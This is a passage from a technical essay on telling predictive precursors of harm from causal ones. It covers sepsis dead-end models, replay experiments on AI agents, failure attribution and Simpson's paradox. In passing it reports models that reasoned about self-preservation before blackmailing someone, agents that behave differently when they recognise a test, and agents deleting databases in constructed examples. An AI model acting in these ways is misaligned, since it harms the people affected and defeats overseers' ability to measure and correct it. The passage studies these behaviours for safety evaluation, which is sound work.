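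- The value would have to measure the probability of the adverse event after each alternative, under a stated policy for the rest of the flight. A reward chosen to separate two groups of flights needn't do this. It also gives lucky crews the same credit as careful ones, because the algorithm sorts flights by outcome.

A flight simulator could test the contrast directly by starting from the same state and trying both decisions. Janakiraman, Matthews and Oza (2018), in *Using ADOPT Algorithm and Operational Data to Discover Precursors*, list "Correlation and not Causation" among ADOPT's features. Their later case studies include flights that lost at least 20 knots of airspeed after take-off, in two of which the analysis pointed to an incorrectly set reference speed. This error seems a more promising candidate for a cause than nearby traffic, because a crew can set the speed correctly.

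### Medical dead ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues look for treatments that lead towards a dead end, a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment they receive. They don't try to find the best treatment, which hospital records may be too limited to reveal.

The method gives a reward of −1 for death and zero for everything else, without discounting later rewards. If Q(s, a) is the highest expected reward after treatment a in state s, then −Q(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that any later treatment can achieve. It is the sum of three probabilities:

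- that the treatment leads directly to a dead end;
- that the patient dies immediately;
- that the patient dies later despite the best possible care.

A state is a dead end exactly when Q(s, a) = −1 for every treatment a. Fatemi and colleagues propose that doctors choose a treatment with probability no greater than 1 + Q(s, a), so if a treatment leaves at best a 20% chance of survival, they should choose it at most 20% of the time.

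This minimum is the same kind of quantity as w, the lowest achievable probability of harm in Baier and colleagues' check for a single state. The minimum can be far below the harm value V(s), which assumes that the agent continues as usual. In the two-credential case, the dangerous phase is a good place for an alarm. Its harm value is 50%, but its minimum is zero because the agent could still avoid harm by stopping.

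Fatemi and colleagues used records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Neural networks estimated values for 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs at four-hour intervals. With the stricter threshold, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It placed 2.7% of the patients who died in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

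The definition of a dead end requires death to be certain, but a red flag requires only that the estimated minimum probability of death be at least 25% and the estimated best chance of recovery be at most 75%. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as a dead end in the mathematical sense.

The records also create a causal problem because they mark death at the last recorded point before an expected death, which may be when staff disconnect life support or when a patient asks for treatment to end. If doctors stop treatment mainly for patients they consider beyond help, the data contain few cases of full treatment in those states. An analyst then can't tell whether the state or the decision to stop treatment made death unavoidable. The requirement of non-zero propensities therefore fails in exactly the states where the method has to consider every possible treatment.

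Fatemi and colleagues offer some evidence against simple confounding. They compared 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors before and after the first flag. The groups had similar estimated values and organ failure scores before the flag, and diverged only afterwards. Better-rated treatments had also been available. The researchers conclude that the two groups were not inherently different. The similarity before the flag makes differences in recorded severity a less likely explanation, but the groups may still have differed in ways that a doctor could see and the database did not include. Fatemi and colleagues leave the causal connection between treatments and outcomes to further work.

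In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) estimate the whole distribution of outcomes after each treatment and use the average of its worst part. They also penalize optimistic estimates for treatments that rarely appear in the records. Warnings came about 10 hours earlier on average than with the older method. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen non-survivor receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Adding only the penalty to the older method raised it to 0.77, so most of this gain did not require the full distribution.

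These figures measure prediction. A score could reach 0.79 by detecting symptoms that no treatment influences, just as re-reading the log predicts deletions. Killian and colleagues say they make no causal claims about each action's effect on the outcome.

Researchers who study AI agents have since adopted a related term, the point of no return, but they define it relative to the agent's own policy. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, it is the earliest tested moment after which the robot's estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. A better robot or a person taking over the controls might still complete the task. *Executable Prefix Values* defends this choice on the grounds that a supervisor needs to know where this particular agent lost the task. Both papers can also avoid the hospital's problem of missing alternatives, because an agent, unlike a patient, can be restored to an earlier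 state and allowed to continue.

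## Testing a precursor by intervening on a running agent

A company that can restore its agent to an earlier state can measure P(H | do(X)) by experiment, so it no longer has to assume that its logs contain every common cause. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Restore the complete state just before the candidate precursor, including the agent's context, its environment and its remaining step budget.
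2. Choose an intervention and a contrast, such as forcing the agent to open the administrator credential and letting it decide for itself.
3. Run the agent forward many times under each condition.
4. Compare the two harm rates and compute a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Repeat from other starting states.

The company in the coding example could use this method to test whether the text of the error log affects the agent's next actions. It would restore runs to the point just before the agent might re-read the log, then force the agent to read it in one group and prevent the agent from reading it in the other. If the text has no effect, about 4.8% of runs in each group will end in a deletion. A small experiment could show similar rates even if the text did have an effect, so the company needs about 880 runs per group to rule out a difference of more than 2 percentage points.

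The starting states should be a random sample from all runs. Most studies of agent failures restart only failed runs, so their results describe only the kind of run that failed. Of the coding agent's 480 deletions, 400 happen with a broken credential. If the company restarted only those 480 runs and forced the agent to open the administrator credential, 35% would end in a deletion, because five sixths of the starting states would have a broken credential. The interventional definition requires the rate across all tasks, which is 16%.

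### Restoring the state

Restored copies of a state can agree with one another and still differ from the original run, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They used an environment in which tools fail at random, and replaced the agent with a fixed script so that any divergence had to come from the environment. They took snapshots of 24 states and restored each one five times. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

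None of these differences changed the final grade, so a check on outcomes alone would have missed them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure and publish how often restored runs agree with the original. They found no earlier agent replay study that had done so.

Estimating a harm rate requires restored runs to have the same distribution of outcomes as ordinary runs. They don't have to be identical replays, because the agent acts partly at random. When both groups start from the same snapshot, the comparison between them is valid for the restored state even if the snapshot is flawed, but the flaw matters when the company applies the result to the original run.

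It is often impossible to repeat a run exactly. Shah notes that the outputs of commercially hosted models vary even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable next word, because of rounding and the way providers batch requests. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Rerunning the whole task at temperature 0 reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Feeding the system its recorded results up to a chosen point, then letting it continue, raised this to 81%, so almost a fifth of these replays lost the original failure even though nothing had been changed.

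### Choosing the intervention

Shah's Causal Agent Replay offers five operations on a step, and each answers its own question:

| Intervention | In the coding example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Force an action | The next command opens the administrator credential | What follows if the agent does this here? |
| Replace an observation | A login attempt reports success instead of an error | Did the agent rely on this information? |
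| Edit the history | The text of the error log disappears from the context | Does it matter what the agent has seen, given the present state of the systems? |
| Redraw a decision | The same model chooses again from the same context | How open is the outcome at this point? |
| Change the policy | A different model takes over | Would another agent avoid the harm from here? |

Forcing the agent to take an action fits the interventional definition most directly. Comparing runs where the action is forced with runs where it is redrawn from the agent's policy shows how much the action adds to the agent's usual risk from that state. If the agent is instead barred from taking the action in the second group of runs, the comparison shows what a ban would achieve.

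Observations are easy to replace because they reach the agent through software that the experimenter controls. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten results that a search returned, then lets the agent continue from the recorded history. Repeating this for every result and every search shows which documents the agent's success depended on. *AgentCheck* (2026) injects twelve kinds of fault into tool responses. Across five configurations, the agents passed about 4 or 5 of 10 tests when a tool returned faulty data, and about 8 to 10 when a tool failed or returned an attack.

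Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways to edit a history. The experimenter can repair an earlier error, insert an error, substitute neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. In one experiment of the last kind that they describe, researchers moved a false claim from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or memory, without changing a word. The model then corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

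Editing an agent's history doesn't change its environment. If the agent has corrupted a file and the experimenter removes the mistake from the agent's context, the file is still corrupt. The edit therefore measures the effect of what the agent knows about the mistake. To measure the mistake's whole effect, the experimenter has to restart the run from a point before the mistake, or repair both the context and the file.

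### How many runs are enough

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file at its third turn and went on to fix a bug. In the replay, the agent read the documentation instead and failed. The paper uses the difference between the two runs as a training signal but notes that a single pair does not establish what the choice contributed, since either run might have ended differently on another try.

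Let p1 and p2 be the harm rates in the two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

runs. Forcing the coding agent to open the administrator credential gives a deletion rate of 16%, compared with 4.8% when it decides for itself, and the formula gives 113 runs per group. A typical experiment of that size would find 18 deletions in one group and 5 in the other. To tell 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 runs per group, because the difference is so small.

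When a harm is rare, restarting runs from a state closer to it reduces the number of replays needed. Suppose every harmful run first passes through a state that occurs in 1% of runs, and the candidate precursor comes after that state. Starting from there, the harm rates in the two groups would be 20% and 10% instead of 0.2% and 0.1%, and about 200 replays per group would be enough. Multiplying the difference by 1% gives the effect across all runs. The replays should start from many different recorded cases of the state, because 200 replays of one case would give a precise estimate for that case only.

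### Redrawing a decision and the run-forward confound

Shah's method of attributing a failure to a step, published in June 2026, relies mainly on resampling steps from the model. It measures the effect of step k as the difference between the harm rate over many resamples of that step and the outcome of the original run. The model generates step k and everything after it, so nobody has to invent a correct action.

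The difficulty is that the model redraws all the later steps as well. An early step that contributed nothing can then show a large effect, because redrawing it gives the agent a second chance at the step that did the damage. Shah calls attention to this confound of running forward, and a constructed example shows how large it can be. A run of four steps ends in harm. Its harm value is 0.05 before step 1 and rises as follows:

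| Step | Harm value before | Harm value after | Rise | Reduction in harm if the agent redraws from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Step 1 did almost nothing, but redrawing it has the largest effect of all.

Shah's solution is to pick the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, whatever the effect's size. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, reasoning that it is the last point at which deciding again could still save the run. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the replays to estimate how much the measured effect varies.

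In the constructed run, the step the rule selects depends on the number of replays. With 20 replays per step, the bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least four replays avoid the harm. The expected number is one at step 4 and six at step 3, so the rule usually selects step 3. With 1,000 replays per step, about 50 avoid the harm at step 4, so the interval excludes zero and the rule selects step 4. The rule does not select step 2, where most of the risk arose, in either case. A minimum effect size would keep the selected step from changing with the number of replays. For example, the rule could select the latest step at which redrawing prevents at least a fifth of the harm, which is step 3 however many replays there are.

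The same replays are also enough to find step 2. Redrawing at step 3 estimates the harm value after step 2, and redrawing at step 2 estimates the value before it. Subtracting the value before from the value after, as in *Executable Prefix Values*, gives the rise of 0.64. A company that has run the replays could publish the harm value at every step and let readers see where it rises.

### Reusing the same random numbers

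Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that more replays do not remove the confound. The example is a chain of four steps:

- a coin toss that influences nothing;
- a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability;
- another coin toss that influences nothing;
- a tool call that copies the retrieved value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's value. In a run where both are 1, redrawing the retrieval lowers the expected outcome from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the first coin toss has the same effect, because the retrieval comes after it.

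Mahale's alternative redraws one step and reuses the original random numbers for all later steps. The coin tosses then have no effect, while the retrieval has an effect of −0.5 and the tool call one of −0.05. But in the 10% of runs where the tool call reverses the value, the retrieval also appears to have no effect, because its direct influence on the outcome and its influence through the tool call cancel exactly. An effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. The method is also hard to apply to language models, since the same random number can select unrelated words once two contexts have diverged.

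Subtracting neighbouring redraws works in this example too. When both values are 1, the expected outcome is 0.5 before the retrieval and 0.95 after it. The retrieval therefore accounts for 0.45, the tool call for 0.05 and the coin tosses for nothing. In runs where the tool call reverses the value, the retrieval still accounts for a rise of 0.45, but the tool call accounts for a fall of 0.45.

Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the chain, and it identified the tool call every time. With reused random numbers, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the 60. Mahale does not consider either answer wrong, because Shah's rule locates the point where the outcome became fixed, while the largest effect locates the step that made the difference. That step is closer to an interventional precursor, since a tool call that merely carries out an earlier decision changes the probability of harm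 very little.

Redrawing a step cannot measure its effect if the agent always makes the same choice there. If the coding agent always opened the administrator credential in some state, redrawing that step would never produce a different action, however dangerous the credential was. The experimenter would have to force a different action.

### Sharing responsibility between steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose harm occurs only if an agent both skips a backup and runs the wrong script, and each mistake has a 30% chance of happening again if the agent redraws that decision. Redrawing the backup decision while holding the wrong script fixed lowers the harm rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 70 points. Redrawing the script decision while holding the skipped backup fixed has the same effect. The two effects add up to 140 points, but redrawing both decisions lowers the rate by only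 91 points, to 9%.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids the double counting. To compute it, we hold the steps at their recorded actions one after another, measure how much each one raises the harm rate, and average over all possible orders. Whichever mistake is added first raises the rate from 9% to 30%, and the other raises it to 100%. Each mistake therefore gets (21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points, and together they account for the full 91-point increase.

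Shah tested the estimator on a synthetic failure with these probabilities. It gave the two responsible steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step a share of about zero. In a second test, on a synthetic model with one decisive step, the latest-step rule correctly identified that step. The validation covers only synthetic models, and the demonstrations use imitation tools, so it remains unknown how well either method works on the failures of real agents.

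Real agents also raise a problem that this synthetic failure doesn't have. Computing a Shapley share requires runs in which a later step stays fixed while the agent redraws an earlier one. In a real log, the later step may make no sense without the earlier one. For example, the agent may enter an access token that it never found in the redrawn run. Mahale reports how plausible such combinations are. In the four-step chain, the policy would make the recorded tool call only one time in ten after the retrieval has changed.

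### Rescuing a failed run

Other researchers look for a replacement action that turns failure into success. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. They built the Who&When dataset from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts labelled the decisive errors. The experts judged what a correction would have done by reading the logs, without running it, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The paper's best automated method identified the same step as the experts in 14.2% of cases.

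*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) carries out the corrections. A language model that sees the failed run and the true solution proposes a corrected action for the first step, and the system continues from there. If the run still fails, the procedure tries the next step. It labels the first step whose correction leads to success. *AgenTracer* also creates failures with a known cause by corrupting one step of a successful run. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures in total.

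In the constructed run above, this procedure would probably select step 1. If the correction leaves the harm value at about 5%, the new run will succeed about 95% of the time, and the search will then stop at step 1, even though the original step 1 was nearly harmless. Choosing the earliest step whose correction prevents the failure gives step 1, choosing the step with the largest rise in harm value gives step 2, and choosing the latest step with a significant effect gives step 3 or 4. Studies looking for the cause of a failure could therefore select different steps of the same run.

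Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, published in May 2026, make several attempts per step. A language model proposes K replacements, and the step's causal responsibility score is 1 if any of them rescues the run and 0 if none does. This makes chance rescues likely. If each replacement succeeds by luck 10% of the time, five attempts give a score of 1 with probability

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%.

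The experiments use K = 3, which gives a step that didn't matter a 27% chance of counting as responsible. In a run of 20 steps, about five would count as responsible even if none of them mattered.

CausalFlow found repairs for 42.7% of 1,299 failures, but its design makes this hard to interpret as a causal result. Where the system could not run the rest of the task, as in web browsing, a language model predicted how the repaired run would end. When the researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two browsing benchmarks, 91% and 86% were correct. The prompts also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one of these benchmarks, where the method had repaired 21.9% of failures. This suggests that many of those repairs depended on information the agent did not have.

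An agent may recover by chance when a failed run is restarted, so testing an intervention requires a control group. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a failed run, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates, which controls for the agent's ordinary chance of recovering and any effect of the restart itself.

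They used this score to compare 13 models at diagnosing 62 failures of agents that ran a simulated online shop. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Requiring a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so a late correction was not enough for some of these failures. With five runs per condition, the score for a single failure has a margin of error of up to about 60 points, so only the averages are reasonably reliable. The agents recovered by themselves in only 3.5% of replays on average, because the researchers had excluded failures with a recovery rate above 20%. Chance probably plays a larger part in an unselected set of failures.

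A rescue also doesn't show that the replaced action was a mistake. The coding agent's owner could save a database by making the agent copy it first, but skipping the copy isn't an error in the great majority of tasks. Canale and Soulis make the same distinction and claim only that their score measures whether an intervention works.

### Attribution without running anything

Replays use a lot of resources, so some researchers try to answer causal questions from the logs alone. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a causal graph from features of the recorded steps, uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among agents, and then simulates what would have happened if a step had gone well. The method identifies the labelled step in up to 36.2% of cases, about twice the best earlier figure they cite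 for Who&When.

The interventions here are calculations in a model fitted to the logs, so unrecorded common causes can still bias the results. The proof that the method recovers the true graph assumes that the recorded context is sufficient. The accuracy figure doesn't test that assumption, because it measures agreement with people who also read only the logs. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out that annotators may consistently judge a step defective even when it has no identifiable effect on the outcome.

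High agreement can also come from how a benchmark is built. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step as the decisive one is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks, but little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a replay can confirm. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found something similar in a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from outside services delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also delivered the attack in 84.6% of the tasks, so their large share of the successes doesn't show that this route is more dangerous than others.

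Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank signals that merely predict success as the weakest evidence, records of which information entered which decision as stronger, and experiments that change a step and run the rest as the strongest. This ranking seems right for causal claims, though a badly controlled replay can be less informative than careful statistical adjustment of good logs.

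### Resampling the steps of a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act, and a sentence in this text can also be a precursor. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) cuts the text at a chosen sentence and has the model write the rest many times. In one case study, models had an opportunity to blackmail someone, and some wrote about preserving themselves before they did it. Those sentences had little causal effect on the blackmail, so a filter that removed them would probably prevent little of it.

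*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step by its advantage, which is how far the step shifts the model's expected result from its usual value. The rise in harm value in the table above is the same kind of quantity. The paper distinguishes advantage from necessity, which concerns what would happen if the step never appeared. For example, a model that is good at logic will evaluate a logical expression correctly when restarted from any step, so no step has any advantage. This is true even if the answer depends on an intermediate result, because the model would derive that result again.

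### Several ways to set the same state

The instruction "set X" can be incomplete, because the effect of X may depend on how it is set. Diet, exercise and illness all reduce body weight but affect survival very differently, so losing weight has no single effect on survival. Likewise, an agent may hold an administrator credential because it searched for one, because a user supplied it or because the experimenter wrote it into the context. If a user supplied the credential, the agent may reasonably infer that it has permission to use it.

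Prevention is just as ambiguous. An experimenter can stop the agent from opening the credential by resampling its decision until the agent chooses something else. Or the system can refuse the request with an error message, and the agent will read the message and may try to work around the refusal. The deletion rate could be zero under one method and substantial under the other.

An experimenter should treat each way of setting X as a separate intervention and state in the claim which one was used. If several ways give similar harm rates, the experimenter can reasonably speak of the effect of X. If the rates differ, the description of X is too coarse, and the experimenter needs to find out which detail matters. A company planning a particular ban should test that exact ban, including the wording of the error message.

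### Histories the agent would never produce

A forced action or an edited context can put the agent in a situation that never arises in normal use, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence about ordinary runs. Macar and colleagues found that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with resampling. They instead generate many continuations and keep those that have the desired property, so the model has written every word itself.

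The rarer the property, the more continuations the experimenter must sample. If the agent opens the administrator credential in 10% of continuations, the experimenter needs about ten samples to get one usable continuation. At 0.1%, the experimenter needs about a thousand. Selecting continuations can also bring back confounding, since sentences that mention the credential may tend to appear with other reckless sentences. The experimenter should therefore keep the selected passage short.

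Recorded runs can also supply realistic steps for an intervention. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) seeds new runs with the opening steps of earlier successful or failed runs, or with all but their last one or two steps. It uses tasks that the agent completes between 20% and 80% of the time, so that the seeded steps can either raise or lower the success rate. When an intervention requires an artificial edit, a neutral edit of the same length serves as a control, showing how much of the effect comes from editing the context at all.

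The model may also rewrite a passage that the experimenter deleted. If it does, the replay hasn't tested what happens without that passage. The experimenter has to check the continuations for repeats and either delete those too or describe the intervention as a single deletion.

### Agents that notice the staging

An agent may behave differently if a situation looks like a test. If it notices equally often in both groups and reacts in the same way, the groups can still be compared, but the measured rates will be wrong. Suppose the coding agent recognises half of the replays in each group as tests and never deletes anything in those. Its deletion rates fall from 16% and 4.8% to 8% and 2.4%. The ratio is unchanged, but the difference shrinks from 11.2 to 5.6 percentage points.

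Forced actions make this worse because they can look odd to the agent. If it recognises 80% of the replays with a forced credential but half of the others, the rates are 3.2% and 2.4%, so a large effect almost disappears.

Replaying runs without any change partly checks whether restoring the agent alters its behaviour. If the harm rate in these replays is close to the 4.8% of ordinary runs, restoring the agent has probably not altered its behaviour much. This check does not cover suspicion aroused by the forced action itself, and the selected continuations of Macar and colleagues are a better remedy for that. If an intervention only adds protection, the company can test it on real tasks instead of staged ones. It can require confirmation before credential access in a random half of those tasks and compare the deletion rates.

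### Tools with side effects

Replaying a run many times must not repeat its real side effects, such as sending emails or deleting databases. Shah leaves tools with such effects out of scope. Luan and colleagues return recorded results for every call before the intervention, so those calls are not executed again. After the intervention, the agent may make calls that were not recorded, and the tools have to respond live. Luan and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if someone resets, isolates or restores the external systems first.

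For databases and files, this is mostly an engineering problem, since the agent can work on a copy and the experimenter can count deleting the copy as harm. Liu and Li list harder cases, including hidden state, irreversible operations and outside services that change between runs. Canale and Soulis avoid these by building the whole shop in software and checking, before each intervention, that the replay reproduces every recorded observation exactly. However, their agents never deal with real payment providers or customers.

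A company can replace the real services with imitations, but the measured effect then also depends on how accurate the imitations are. It can also define the harm as an earlier event in the chain, such as the wrongful cancellation of an order, which an experimenter can count, instead of the customer's reaction, which nobody can replay.

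## Cases where the two definitions disagree

A state can meet one definition of a precursor and fail the other. A state that fails both can still be dangerous, or can have caused the harm in a particular run. All figures in this table are constructed.

| Case | Does it raise the probability of harm? | Does forcing it, compared with forbidding it, raise the harm rate? | What exposes the difference |
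|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom: the coding agent re-reads the error log | Yes, 13.7% against 2.0% | No, 4.8% either way | The gap disappears among tasks with the same credential condition |
| Substitute: an agent uses credential A when B would do as well | Yes, 50% against 5.6% | Only if an agent without A stops instead of turning to B | What the agent does when it can't use A |
| Cause that looks protective: write access | No, 3.5% against 7.8% | Yes, 9.6% against 4.8% | The gap changes sign among tasks with the same credential condition |
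| Danger behind a safeguard: a reviewer stops most runs in a risky state | No, 2.5% against 5% | No with the reviewer, yes without (50% against 5%) | The harm rate in test runs without the reviewer |
| Effects that cancel: contraceptive pills and blood clots | No, 2.2% either way | No, 2.2% either way | An effect appears when one of the two paths is blocked |
| Harm from the safer option: a clean-up script deletes a database | No, 5% against 20% | No, 5% against 20% | The log of that particular run |

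### Write access and Simpson's paradox

In a variant of the coding example, some tasks come with write access to the production database (W). The system that grants it turns down most tasks whose credential fails a check, so write access goes to 10% of tasks with a broken credential and 60% of the rest. Over 10,000 tasks the expected counts are these:

| | With write access | Without write access |
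|---|---|---|
| Credential broken | 200 runs, 80 deletions (40%) | 1,800 runs, 360 deletions (20%) |
| Credential works | 4,800 runs, 96 deletions (2%) | 3,200 runs, 32 deletions (1%) |
| Total | 5,000 runs, 176 deletions (3.5%) | 5,000 runs, 392 deletions (7.8%) |

Write access doubles the risk in both kinds of task, yet the runs that have it end in a deletion less than half as often. The mix of tasks explains this. Only 4% of the runs with write access have a broken credential, compared with 36% of the runs without it:

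with W: 0.04 · 40% + 0.96 · 2% = 3.5%,

without W: 0.36 · 20% + 0.64 · 1% = 7.8%.

Back-door adjustment gives both sides the mix found in all tasks, where 20% of credentials are broken:

P(H | do(W)) = 0.2 · 40% + 0.8 · 2% = 9.6%,

P(H | do(not W)) = 0.2 · 20% + 0.8 · 1% = 4.8%.

If a company trusted the totals and granted write access everywhere, deletions would rise from 568 to 960 per 10,000 tasks. If it withdrew write access instead, they would fall to 480.

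Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which smokers mostly live in the country. If city pollution causes more lung cancer than smoking does, smokers may get less lung cancer than non-smokers overall, even though smoking raises the risk in both places. A common cause can therefore hide a real cause as well as suggest a false one. Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms pointed out around 1980 that such reversals are a problem for theories that define causes by probability-raising.

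With the other numbers unchanged, the raw comparison has the wrong sign if fewer than about a third of the tasks with a broken credential get write access, so the reversal doesn't require an extreme allocation. If the share is between a third and 60%, the comparison has the right sign but understates the effect. Such reversals may be fairly common in well-run companies, because careful people give dangerous permissions to the tasks they trust most.

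Splitting the data isn't always right. Suppose the company grants write access to a random half of tasks, and write access lets the agent renew a credential that is about to expire. Credentials then end up broken in 4% of tasks with write access and 36% of tasks without it. Every count in the table could be the same as before, but the credential's condition is now a mediator. The unsplit totals therefore give the correct deletion rates, which are 3.5% when write access is forced and 7.8% when it is forbidden. To choose between the two readings, the analyst has to know whether the credential broke before or after the company granted access.

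### A reviewer who hides a danger

Suppose that an agent enters a certain state in 10% of its runs, and that harm follows half the time if nobody intervenes. A human reviewer gets an alert whenever the agent enters the state and stops 95% of these runs before they do any harm. The harm rate after the state is therefore

0.05 · 50% = 2.5%.

In the other runs, which nobody reviews, the harm rate is 5%. Suppose also that the state and the harm have no common cause.

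The state is then not a precursor under either definition. Observing it lowers the probability of harm from 5% to 2.5%, and forcing it does the same because the reviewer gets the same alert. The interventional definition implies that the company would halve its harm rate by forcing every run into the state instead of keeping every run out of it. That is doubtful in practice, since the reviewer would have ten times as many runs to check and would probably miss more of them.

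The disagreement here is about what to hold fixed. The total effect of the state includes everything that happens in response to it, including the reviewer's decision:

P(H | do(X)) − P(H | do(not X)) = 2.5% − 5% = −2.5 points.

A direct effect leaves the reviewer's response out, by setting it to the same value on both sides:

P(H | do(X), do(no review)) − P(H | do(not X), do(no review)) = 50% − 5% = +45 points.

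The remaining −47.5 points are the effect that passes through the reviewer. The interventional definition uses the total effect, which is appropriate for predicting harm while the reviewer stays in place. The company needs the direct effect to decide whether to keep the reviewer. Removing the reviewer would double the company's overall harm rate from 4.75% to 9.5%.

The total effect also depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. Runs that enter the state have a lower harm rate than average only if the reviewer stops more than 90% of them. If the reviewer stops 80%, their harm rate is 10%, twice the rate in other runs.

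The direct effect is hard to estimate from ordinary logs. The runs that the reviewer let through end in harm 50% of the time, which is correct only if the reviewer misses runs at random. If the reviewer catches the worst runs, the rest are milder than average and the estimate is too low. Counting every stopped run as a harm gives 97.5%, which is far too high because half of the stopped runs would have ended well. The most reliable method is to restore some of the runs in an isolated copy of the system and let them continue without review.

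#### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical project from the mid-1990s in which a safeguard hid a danger in this way. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was present in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

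Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using them on patients. They were confident that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they couldn't find out what similar patterns the networks contained.

Asthma corresponds to the risky state and intensive care to the reviewer. Testing the model on more patients would not have revealed the problem, because the same kind of care had protected them too. Such a test measures P(death | asthma) under existing care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs P(death | asthma, do(outpatient care)).

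Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the doctors also offered the explanation that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and get help sooner. He also argues that whether the pattern is right or wrong depends on how the model is used. An insurance company forecasting deaths should keep the pattern in the model, but a hospital using the model to decide on admissions should not.

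When Caruana and colleagues trained a more transparent model on data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, asthma again appeared to lower the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, and the researchers suspect the same reason. In this model, asthma makes a separate contribution to the predicted risk, so an expert can delete that contribution or change its sign. But if hardly any patients with asthma went without intensive treatment, the data can't show how large the corrected contribution should be, and the expert has to supply that from medical knowledge.

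A company could make the same mistake with an agent if it trained a monitor on reviewed runs and then used the monitor's scores to decide which runs to review. The monitor would estimate the risk of harm in the dangerous state at 2.5%, so the company would stop reviewing runs that reach that state, and half of them would end in harm.

### Effects that cancel

The reviewer more than offsets the danger of the state. Two influences can also balance exactly, as in Hesslow's example, where contraceptive pills cause as many blood clots as they prevent by preventing pregnancies. Suppose that 30% of women become pregnant without the pill and 5% with it, and that the risks of a clot are these:

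| | If pregnant | If not pregnant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pill | 5% | 1% | 0.30 · 5% + 0.70 · 1% = 2.2% |
| With the pill | 6% | 2% | 0.05 · 6% + 0.95 · 2% = 2.2% |

The pill adds one percentage point of risk whether or not a woman is pregnant. Pregnancy adds four points, and the pill prevents it in 25% of women, which removes one point on average. A randomised trial would correctly find no total effect, but the pill doubles the risk for a woman who can't become pregnant.

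Methods that infer a causal graph from correlations often assume that influences never cancel exactly, a condition known as faithfulness. In these data, pills and clots are uncorrelated overall but correlated once pregnancy is held fixed, which is the pattern of a collider. Without information about the order of events, a method that assumes faithfulness would therefore get the graph wrong, inferring that pills and clots both influence pregnancy.

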